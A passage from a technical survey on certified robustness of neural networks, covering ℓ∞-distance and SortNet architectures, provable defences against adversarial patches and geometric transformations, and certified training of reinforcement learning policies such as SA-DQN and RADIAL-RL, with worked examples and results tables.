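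For example, take the input x = (0.7, 0.8, 0.4) and a neuron with w = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and b = 0. The absolute differences are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the output is the largest of these, 0.5. Under perturbations of up to ε = 0.1, the output stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose this neuron represents class A, and a second neuron, with w = (0.6, 0.7, 0.6) and b = 0, represents class B. The second neuron's output is 0.2. Since a smaller distance means a better match, each class's score is its output with the sign reversed. The scores are −0.5 for A and −0.2 for B, so the network predicts B with a margin of 0.3, and the certified radius is half of that, 0.15. The certificate is exact here, because lowering the first and third values of x by 0.15 makes both distances 0.35.

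The construction does not carry over to ℓ1 or ℓ2. A neuron that measures ℓ1 distance is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ1, but all n neurons of a layer can change by ε at once, which adds up to an ℓ1 distance of nε at the layer's output. In ℓ2 the factor is √n. Only the ℓ∞ norm avoids this growth, because it equals the largest single change. An ℓ∞ certificate also covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls of the same radius, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ1 or ℓ2 length of the perturbation. However, a radius of 8/255 is small for either norm.

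In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved that a two-layer network can certify every training image at radius r if images of different classes are more than 2r apart. The first layer has one neuron per training image, which computes the input's distance to that image. The second layer gives each class a score equal to the negative distance to its nearest training image. At a training image, its own class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2r, so the certified radius is at least r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255, and for MNIST it is 0.369. The result shows that the architecture does not prevent robust solutions, but it does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

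They contrast this with a 2021 proof that IBP cannot fully certify any conventional network on a certain set of three points at the largest radius their separation allows. However, by the 2020 approximation theorem, for any smaller radius IBP can certify some ReLU network on those points.

### Training with a softened maximum

The output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron depends only on the coordinate where the input and weights differ most, so the gradient usually has a single nonzero entry. When Zhang and colleagues trained such networks directly, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch.

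They therefore replaced the ℓ∞ norm during training with an ℓp norm, which takes every coordinate into account. If a coordinate's difference is a fraction q of the largest difference, its gradient is q^(p−1) times that of the coordinate with the largest difference. For q = 0.9, this factor is 0.48 at p = 8 and 0.00003 at p = 100. Training starts at p = 8, gradually raises p to 1,000, and ends with a few epochs at p = ∞, which restores the guarantee.

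ℓ∞-distance networks keep only the shift from batch normalisation, because rescaling would alter the Lipschitz constant. To make deep networks trainable, one weight of each neuron is initially set to −10. That coordinate then dominates the maximum, and after the shift the neuron passes on that one input.

The first CIFAR-10 network had six fully connected ℓ∞-distance layers and certified 33.3% of test images at 8/255. Adding a small conventional network on top raised this to 35.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.8% to 50.8%. The ℓ∞-distance layers map a ball of radius ε into a ball of radius ε, so only the two conventional layers needed interval bound propagation (IBP), but computing the certificate now took more than a simple subtraction.

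Zhang and colleagues later traced the modest results to a conflict between the ℓp norm and the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a threshold θ. A margin of 16/255 is enough to certify a radius of 8/255, but the original training had needed θ = 80/255, and only 1.62% of the training images reached that threshold. For the rest, the hinge loss was linear, so training maximised their average margin regardless of the radius.

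This happened because a layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs can stretch ℓ∞ distances by a factor of d^(1/p). For the six-layer network at p = 8, these factors multiply to about 568. Early in training, a margin of 16/255 therefore guaranteed almost no robustness, and margins collapsed as p rose. By then the gradients were too sparse to restore them.

The new loss has two terms:

L = λ · (cross-entropy of s · scores) + min{ max(0, 1 − M/θ), 1 }

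Here M is the margin of the correct class and s is a trainable scale. Cross-entropy keeps enlarging margins whatever the Lipschitz constant is, so it dominates while p is small. Its weight λ falls towards zero as p grows, which leaves the clipped hinge loss. The hinge loss is 0 for margins above θ and 1 for every misclassified image, so late training concentrates on correctly classified images that can still become certifiable.

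The table compares the two losses on the same six-layer architecture for CIFAR-10.

| ℓ∞ radius | Clean, hinge loss (%) | Certified, hinge loss (%) | Clean, new loss (%) | Certified, new loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.3 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| 8/255 | 56.8 | 33.3 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
| 16/255 | 55.1 | 19.3 | 48.5 | 29.0 |

The improvement grows with the radius, though at the two larger radii it comes with a loss of clean accuracy.

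### Why weighted sums fall short

A conventional network can also be made 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ by keeping the sum of each neuron's absolute weights to at most 1 and using activation functions with slopes no steeper than 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that such networks cannot give good certificates even for very simple tasks.

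Their tasks are Boolean functions, which map vectors of zeros and ones to 0 or 1. Any two different vectors of zeros and ones are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so some classifier always has a certified radius of 1/2 at every input. But for every non-constant Boolean function of d variables that depends only on the number of ones, there is a dataset on which no network of this conventional type can certify a radius above 1/(2d).

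The logical OR, which is 0 only if all inputs are 0, shows where the limit comes from. Compare the all-zero input with the d inputs that contain a single 1:

1. When input i changes from 0 to 1, a first-layer neuron changes by at most |wᵢ|. Its changes over all d cases therefore add up to at most 1.
2. A neuron in the next layer combines these changes with absolute weights that also add up to at most 1, so its own changes again total at most 1. The same is true at any depth.
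3. The network has two scores, one for each answer, so their changes total at most 2. In at least one of the d cases, the difference between the scores changes by no more than 2/d.
4. In that case the answer must still switch from 0 to 1. The margins before and after the switch add up to at most 2/d, so one of them is at most 1/d and certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d).

With 3,072 inputs, the limit is 0.00016, or about 1/24 of a colour step. The fixed total weight has to be divided among all the inputs, even though any one of them can determine the answer.

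The same sum rules out a good approximation of the maximum. When one input rises from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0, the maximum rises by 1, but for at least one choice of input the network's output changes by at most 1/d. The network must therefore be wrong by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) somewhere. For large d, this is close to 1/2, the largest error of a network that always outputs 1/2. Zhang and colleagues proved this bound for every order statistic (the k-th largest of d values).

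Anil and colleagues had attributed the weakness of such networks to activations that shrink the gradient. That cannot be the full explanation in ℓ∞, because the new result also applies to the activation |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

The theorem limits only the certificate, because rescaling a ReLU network to meet the weight limit shrinks its margins without changing its predictions. The bound does not apply directly to photographs, whose classes usually differ in many pixels at once, but it is consistent with results on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white and conventional Lipschitz networks give poor ℓ∞ certificates.

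MaxMin networks avoid the theorem's limitation only when they are deep. Each layer compares values in pairs, so finding the maximum of d values takes about log₂ d layers, or 10 for an MNIST image. Representing every Boolean function takes a depth proportional to d. The networks researchers had trained had at most four layers. One with GroupSort activations certified about 2% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3.

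An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes the maximum in a single step. If every wᵢ and b equal −c, with c large enough to make all the sums xᵢ + c positive, then

u(x) = max |xᵢ + c| − c = max xᵢ

For OR, a network can use max xᵢ as the score for the answer 1 and compute 1 − max xᵢ in a second layer as the score for 0. The margin is then 1 at every Boolean input, which certifies the full ℓ∞ radius of 1/2. Two layers can represent any Boolean function and any order statistic.

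### SortNet

SortNet, from the same 2022 paper, uses all the order statistics instead of only the largest. Each neuron computes

y = w · sort(σ(x + b)), with the absolute weights adding up to at most 1

where b is a vector of offsets, σ is an activation and the sort puts the largest value first. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞: if no value changes by more than ε, the k-th largest cannot either. With σ(x) = |x| and w = (1, 0, 0, …), this is the ℓ∞-distance neuron without its output bias.

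Sorting thousands of values for every neuron takes too long in training. Zhang and colleagues avoid the sort by fixing the weights to a geometric series, wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. The weighted sum then equals the average maximum after randomly setting each value to zero with probability ρ. For example, with ρ = 0.5 and the values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted sum and the average maximum are both 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.1 + 0.125 · 0.1 = 0.2875. Training can therefore replace the sort with one random draw, much like dropout. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 13 to 14 seconds on one graphics card.

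### Comparison with bound-trained ReLU networks

In February 2026, De Palma compared his best method, CC-Dist, with the strongest published results and still listed SortNet as the best-performing 1-Lipschitz architecture for ℓ∞. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent for single networks, not averages.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet | IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.7 / 56.9 | 68.1 / 56.2 | 81.6 / 64.6 |
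| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 55.1 / 35.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.7 / 18.2 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.8 / 9.5 | 16.0 / 6.1 | 28.2 / 14.0 |

ReLU networks lead at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SortNet does about as well as plain IBP, while CC-Dist certifies almost eight points more than SortNet, with much higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, SortNet certifies over four points more than CC-Dist or AD-CERT, at similar clean accuracy. ℓ∞ architectures also lead at 16/255, where the ℓ∞-distance network certified 29.0% and IBP 24.5%.

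A better verifier could not close the gap to SortNet at 8/255, because CC-Dist networks average only 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points below SortNet's certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this setting. However, his adversarially trained CNN-7 teacher reaches 41.6% under AutoAttack, so the limitation would have to be specific to ReLU networks that can be certified.

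Zhang and colleagues argue that at small radii a network gains little from being 1-Lipschitz, while the difficulties of optimisation and generalisation remain. The layers may also matter, because SortNet's CIFAR-10 network is fully connected and lacks the convolutions that help CNN-7 with images. ReLU networks have also received more attention, with expressive losses and robust teachers added to their training since SortNet's 2022 results. Generated training images have improved SortNet's result at 8/255, and De Palma proposes trying robust teachers on 1-Lipschitz networks too.

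## Certified defences against patches and geometric transformations

The certificates described so far cover a norm ball around an image. No useful norm ball contains the change caused by a sticker on a road sign or a slight tilt of the camera, though both look minor to a person. A 5 × 5 sticker on a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 colour values from one extreme to the other. An ℓ∞ ball that allows this has radius 1 and contains every possible image. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of √75 ≈ 8.7, about 20 times the standard 108/255. Even shifting the image by one pixel usually takes it outside the standard ℓ∞ radii.

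Both kinds of change are limited in other ways, though. A sticker leaves most of the image unchanged, and a rotation depends on a single number, its angle. The defences in this section use these limits.

### Interval bounds for every patch position

In the usual patch threat model, the attacker replaces one square region anywhere in the image with arbitrary pixels. The defender knows only an upper limit on the square's size.

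Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, first showed that two existing defences fail against attackers who know about them. One, local gradient smoothing, suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. With 42 × 42 patches on ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 78% under an attack that ignored the smoothing to 14% under one that took it into account.

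The first certified defence against patches used IBP. For one patch position, every value inside the patch gets the interval [0, 1] and every value outside keeps an interval of width zero. Certifying an image requires the worst margin over all positions, and a 5 × 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 of them on a CIFAR-10 image. Training small networks on all positions took 45.8 GPU-hours on average and certified 22.0% of test images. Training on ten random positions per image took 0.8 GPU-hours and certified 18.6%, with the final check still covering every position.

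The time saved made it possible to train a larger network, which reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy after 15.4 GPU-hours. Training it on all patch positions would have taken almost 15 days. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Counting the votes a patch can change

A small patch can affect almost every feature in an ordinary network because the features have large receptive fields. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image it depends on. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, the final features have receptive fields of 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the image. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, used patches covering 3% of the pixels to fool this network on 99.9% of the ImageNet images they tried.

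PatchGuard instead uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 in which smaller convolution kernels reduce the receptive fields to 17 × 17 pixels. Each feature then gives its own evidence for every class, and the network adds up the evidence. For a patch of width p, receptive fields of width r and a distance of s pixels between neighbouring fields, the patch can affect a window of at most w × w features, where

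w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, w is 6. On a 224 × 224 image, the patch can therefore affect at most 36 of the 676 features (26 × 26).

Suppose each feature casts one vote, with 300 votes for the correct class and 250 for the strongest rival, and no 6 × 6 window contains more than 20 votes for the correct class. Under plain majority voting, a patch could take 20 votes from the correct class and, if the rival had none in that window, give the rival 36 more. The rival would then win 286 to 280.

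Before counting the votes for a class, PatchGuard removes the window that contains the most of them. Whatever the attacker puts in the patch, the window removed for the rival class has at least as many rival votes as the patch does, so the rival ends up with at most the 250 votes it started with. The correct class can lose up to 20 votes to the patch and another 20 to its own mask, which leaves at least 260, so the prediction is certified. Masking matters even more for the scores that PatchGuard actually adds up, because they have no upper limit and a single corrupted feature could otherwise decide the result.

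### Classifying one band at a time

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits a patch's influence by classifying one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. Bands of width s are taken at every horizontal position, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. A patch of width m overlaps at most m + s − 1 bands. Switching one band's vote from the winner to a rival reduces the lead by two, so the prediction is certified if the winner leads by more than 2(m + s − 1).

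A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can affect 8 of the 32 bands of width 4. A vote of 25 to 7 is certified because the patch can at worst change it to 17 to 15. The method is a form of randomized smoothing, but there are few enough bands to classify them all instead of sampling, so the certificate is exact rather than probabilistic.

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy. Training took 2.5 GPU-hours. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of 299 × 299 images against 42 × 42 patches, with 44.6% clean accuracy.

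Vision transformers suit this approach better than convolutional networks because they divide an image into square blocks called tokens, and blocks outside the band can be left out of the computation. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports much better certified accuracy than earlier smoothing and inference up to two orders of magnitude faster, leaving it only two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet.

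### Agreement under two masks

Small receptive fields and narrow bands both limit clean accuracy because they give the classifier too little context. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this by masking a small part of the image and giving the rest to any ordinary classifier. Its masks are placed so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, 36 overlapping masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough.

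The defence has three steps:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose prediction differs from the most common one, and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all the new predictions agree with the first, return that class.
3. If no masked image passes this test, return the most common prediction from step 1.

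To certify a clean test image, one checks that the classifier is correct under every pair of masks, which means running it on 666 different images. If it is correct on all of them, the defence returns the correct class for every possible patch. In step 1, the mask that covers the patch gives the correct class, so the predictions cannot all agree on a wrong one. A wrong prediction cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct class. If the correct class is not the most common prediction, the mask that covers the patch passes step 2, since all its doubly masked images are free of the patch. Otherwise, step 3 returns the correct class.

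PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

The proof fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. Allowing for other shapes or a second patch lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 ImageNet images against a square covering 1% of the pixels, but 49.8% against every rectangle of up to that area and 45.8% against two squares of 1% each.

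### Accuracy against computing time

PatchCleanser classifies every image at least 36 times, while PatchGuard runs its network once. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches by splitting a 12-layer vision transformer in two. The first part runs once, and its attention layers work only within small groups of tokens, which limits how many features a patch can corrupt. Double masking then removes corrupted features instead of pixels, so only the second part has to run again for each mask. If the split comes after the last attention layer, the second part is just an average and a linear classifier, and repeating it takes almost no time.

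The table gives their ImageNet measurements for one 32 × 32 patch (2% of the pixels) placed anywhere on a 224 × 224 image. PatchCleanser's accuracies are slightly lower than in its own paper because this comparison used no extra training data.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended vision transformer | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
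| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, fastest | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, most robust | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, groups of 14 × 2 tokens, split after layer 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, groups of 14 × 2 tokens, split after layer 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
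| PatchCURE, groups of 14 × 2 tokens, split before layer 1 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, groups of 2 × 2 tokens, split before layer 1 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 |

The fastest PatchCURE network is about as fast as the undefended transformer, and its certified accuracy is 18 points higher than PatchGuard's. The fastest smoothed vision transformer runs at about a ninth of the undefended transformer's speed in this comparison, so the method looks slower here than in its own paper.

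Moving the split from the last layer to the first makes PatchCURE almost ten times slower but adds fewer than four points of certified accuracy. The shape of the groups matters more. By the formula for w, a 32-pixel patch can affect two of the seven groups of 14 × 2 tokens, but only four of the 49 groups of 2 × 2 tokens. Smaller groups therefore need smaller masks but more of them, which increases computing time.

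Guaranteeing only that an attack will be detected is weaker but easier. An older masking defence called Minority Reports raises an alarm whenever masked predictions disagree, and Xiang and colleagues found that it certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. But an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, so the defence is useful only if a person or another system can take over. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) ran real patch attacks on defences of this type. The share of images the defences protected was much closer to the certified share on ImageNet than on a simpler dataset of traffic signs.

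### Recent work on patches

Many later papers build on PatchCleanser's double masking. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps the procedure but changes how the classifier is trained. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images with several labels and still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single labels. Later that year, *CertMask* claimed higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier defences, with certification compute that grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of masks.

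All these certified accuracies were measured on clean test images, but once a classifier is in use, its input may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this case using the fact that if an input x̂ is a patched version of a clean image x, then x is also a patched version of x̂, with the original pixels as the patch. A certificate that no patch can change the prediction at x̂ therefore proves that the prediction at x is the same. Double masking rarely gives such a certificate for an attacked image, because an effective patch makes the masked predictions disagree. Voting over bands can give one if the lead still meets the condition after the attack. But according to *MRCert*, existing methods that can certify attacked images are less accurate on clean ones.

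### From a rotation angle to pixel bounds

When software rotates an image, each pixel of the new image corresponds to a position in the old one, usually between pixel centres. Bilinear interpolation computes the new pixel's value as a weighted average of the four pixels nearest that position. As the angle varies, the position moves along an arc and the weights change. Scaling and shifting also move the position and change the weights. To certify a range of angles, a verifier needs bounds on every pixel's value that hold throughout the range.

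Using a separate interval for each pixel is sound but loose. Suppose a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0 shifts right by t pixels, where t is between 0 and 0.5. The second value becomes 1 − t and the third becomes t, so their sum is always 1. Intervals bound the second value by [0.5, 1] and the third by [0, 0.5], which allows any sum from 0.5 to 1.5. Bounds that are linear in t are exact here and keep the relationship between the two pixels.

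Balunović and colleagues introduced DeepG in 2019. It computes linear bounds on each pixel's value as functions of the transformation's parameters. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that these bounds describe a region containing every transformed image, which DeepG passes to the DeepPoly relaxation. The bounds are not exact for rotations because the interpolation weights involve sines and cosines, and the formula changes whenever the sampled point moves between a different set of four pixels. Splitting the range of angles tightens the bounds. This is practical because a rotation, a scaling and a shift in two directions have only four parameters in total.

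*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduced GCERT, which produces the transformed images with a generative network. On 100 MNIST images, the average distance between GCERT's lower and upper bounds was about 40% smaller than DeepG's. GCERT took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics card, compared with 2 seconds for DeepG on ordinary processors.

### Training on geometric bounds

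Two seconds per image is far too slow for training. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) presented a verifier that runs on graphics cards and is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier geometric verifiers. It made deterministic certified training against geometric transformations possible for the first time. They report the best deterministic certified accuracy and clean accuracy on several datasets, and the first geometric verification of a network for autonomous driving.

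In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG, a verification tool that tightens the linear bounds and runs on graphics cards. They report that it is more precise and faster than earlier tools.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for large networks that searches for the worst combination of transformations without analysing the network's layers. It takes a few seconds per image for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width. However, the search can only rule out a worse transformation between the points it has tried if there is a bound on how fast the network's output changes between them.

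### What equivariant architectures guarantee

A layer is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. Convolutions with stride 1 and wrap-around edges are equivariant to shifts by whole pixels. If the network then averages over all positions, its scores don't change under such shifts. Other designs keep the scores unchanged under rotations by 90 degrees. These guarantees hold for every image and need no verifier, since the transformations only rearrange pixels.

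Architectural guarantees for exact pixel rearrangements, such as whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns, do not extend to transformations that require interpolation. Suppose a network computes ReLU(v − 0.6) for each pixel value v and adds up the results. For the row 0, 1, 0 the score is 0.4, and it stays 0.4 after a shift by one whole pixel. After a shift by half a pixel, the row is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and the score is 0. Similarly, an architecture that handles quarter turns exactly can fail on a rotation of three degrees, and certifying that rotation requires bounds on the pixel values. Real camera movements also bring new content into the picture at the edges, which no rearrangement of the old pixels can reproduce.

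## Certified training of reinforcement learning policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an agent's next action from what the agent observes. The environment then returns a numerical reward, and training tries to maximise the total reward over time. The value function Q(s, a) gives the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. When the policy is a neural network, a small change in the observation can change the action.

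### An adversary that changes only the observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a different team from the one behind ℓ∞-distance networks, defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each state s, it specifies a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the policy, usually an ℓ∞ ball around s. Each step works as follows:

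1. The environment is in state s, and the adversary chooses an observation ŝ from B(s).
2. The policy chooses an action based on ŝ.
3. The environment determines the reward and the next state from that action and the true state s.

For example, if a car's GPS reading is wrong, the wall beside the road stays where it is, but the car may steer into it.

In reinforcement learning, a changed action leads to a different state and may alter everything that follows, whereas in classification an error on one image has no effect on the next. An adversary can therefore use early changes that look harmless to steer the agent into a state where a later mistake will be disastrous.

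A three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much this changes the problem. In state 1, only action 2 earns a reward of 1, and in states 2 and 3, only action 1 does. Later rewards count slightly less because of a discount factor γ = 0.99, so earning 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

A policy that picks the rewarding action for the state it sees is worth 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack. Choosing at random is worth 50 in both cases. Always taking action 1 is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. No policy is best from every state under attack, because getting 100 from states 2 and 3 requires always taking action 1, which does worse from state 1 than choosing at random. Ordinary decision processes, which have no attacker, always have a policy that is best from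 every state.

### Certifying one action

A deep Q-network (DQN) computes Q(s, a) for every action and takes the greedy action, the one with the highest value. It works like a classifier whose classes are actions, so IBP or CROWN bounds apply directly. Suppose the bounds over B(s) are

Q(a₁) in [2.1, 2.9] and Q(a₂) in [1.0, 2.0]

The lowest value of a₁ exceeds the highest value of a₂, so no allowed observation can change the greedy action. If the second interval reached 2.3, the intervals would overlap and the action would not be certified.

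The action certification rate is the share of steps in test episodes at which such a proof succeeds. Unlike certified accuracy, it doesn't compare the action with a correct label, so a policy that always takes the same bad action scores 100%.

Robot controllers usually output continuous quantities such as joint torques, and almost any perturbation changes these slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound how much the action can change, instead of proving that it stays the same.

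### From certified actions to total reward

If every action in a recorded episode of a game has a certificate, the adversary cannot change the first action, so it cannot change the second state, and so on to the end. This certifies the episode's total reward, but only for the same starting conditions and random events. Zhang and colleagues certified test episodes of the Atari game Pong this way.

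If even one step lacks a certificate, the agent may leave the recorded path there, and the later certificates then apply to states it never visits. A policy with a certification rate of 99% can therefore still have a worst-case reward of zero. With continuous actions, even certified steps allow small deviations that can add up.

One way to bound a policy's total reward under attack is to follow every sequence of actions the adversary might be able to cause and take the lowest total. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, call this the absolute worst-case reward. It is a lower bound if the policy and the environment are deterministic. But 20 uncertified steps with two possible actions each already produce more than a million action sequences.

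They also propose an estimate that takes less computation, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it takes the possible action with the lowest Q-value and follows only that path. The estimate can be too high, because an action with a higher Q-value may lead to less reward later. It can also be too low, because loose bounds may include actions that no observation triggers. In a small test on the game Freeway, it equalled the absolute worst-case reward at three radii and overestimated it in 3 of 40 episodes at two others.

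A recursion avoids listing the sequences. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, define the worst-case value of a policy by

Q_worst(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and A(s′) contains every action that some observation in B(s′) would trigger. Applying this formula repeatedly provably converges to the policy's exact worst-case value. Network bounds can supply a set that contains all of A(s′) and possibly extra actions, so the result is a lower bound on that value. The guarantee requires solving the recursion exactly, which is impossible for Atari because there are too many possible screens.

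Zhang and colleagues also proved a general limit on the loss of value:

loss ≤ 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · D

R is the largest absolute reward in one step. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at an allowed observation of it, and it ranges from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the theorem bounds the loss by 19,802 · R · D, but the loss can never exceed 200R. This bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a DQN, D is either 0 or 1. The result is more useful as a reason to train policies with stable actions than as a certificate.

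### Training for stable actions

The methods of Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for unstable actions to standard training algorithms. For a DQN, whose greedy action on the true state is a*, the penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

It stops falling once a* leads every other action by a small constant c throughout B(s). By the bounds in the example above, the inner maximum is at most 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1.

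SA-DQN, the resulting method, can approximate the inner maximum with PGD or with a convex relaxation that combines interval and backward bounds. The PGD version kept the maximum score of 21 in Pong under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, but its certification rate was zero in all four Atari games. With the relaxation, the rate was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. As in image classification, the network was easy to certify only when it was trained on bounds. Training took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for an ordinary DQN.

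SA-PPO applies the idea to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a policy's action probabilities directly. For continuous actions, the policy network outputs the mean μ(s) of a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and the penalty is

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

This limits how far the distribution can move, and so limits D in the theorem. The gradient of this expression is zero at ŝ = s, so an attack starting there would never move. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search (SGLD) or use a convex relaxation.

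### Penalising the overlaps that matter

SA-DQN penalises any change of action, even if the new action is almost as good. RADIAL-RL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, weights each overlap between Q-value intervals by how much the agent could lose. If a is the chosen action and d(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) is its advantage over another action y, the added loss is

sum over y of d(y) · max(0, upper bound of Q(y) − lower bound of Q(a) + d(y)/2)

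Suppose the unperturbed values in the earlier example are 2.5 for a₁ and 1.5 for a₂. Then d(a₂) = 1 and the term is 1 · (2.0 − 2.1 + 0.5) = 0.4, so training keeps separating the intervals even though the action is already certified. A third action with value 2.4 and interval [2.0, 2.8] overlaps the interval of a₁, but its term is only 0.1 · (2.8 − 2.1 + 0.05) = 0.075.

RADIAL-RL computes the intervals with IBP, which makes it faster than SA-DQN. It takes 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. The table gives average rewards from Oikarinen and colleagues. Both robust methods trained for a radius of 1/255, and the last two columns use the same radius.

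| Game and method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case | Actions certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 | 0 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 21.0 | 100 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4 |
| Freeway, DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 100 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 99.8 |
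| BankHeist, DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 1,197 | 97.6 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 1,345 | 98.1 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 0 | 60.2 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 99.4 |

At a radius of 1/255, robust training reduces clean reward little or not at all in these games. The certificates do not extend beyond their radius. SA-DQN certified every action in Pong at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN certified fewer actions in Pong but still won at 5/255, so a higher certification rate does not necessarily mean a more robust agent.

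In RoadRunner, SA-DQN's reward barely falls under PGD attacks, but its greedy worst-case reward is zero. Either PGD missed a much stronger attack or the bounds allowed actions that no attack can cause, and the table doesn't show which.

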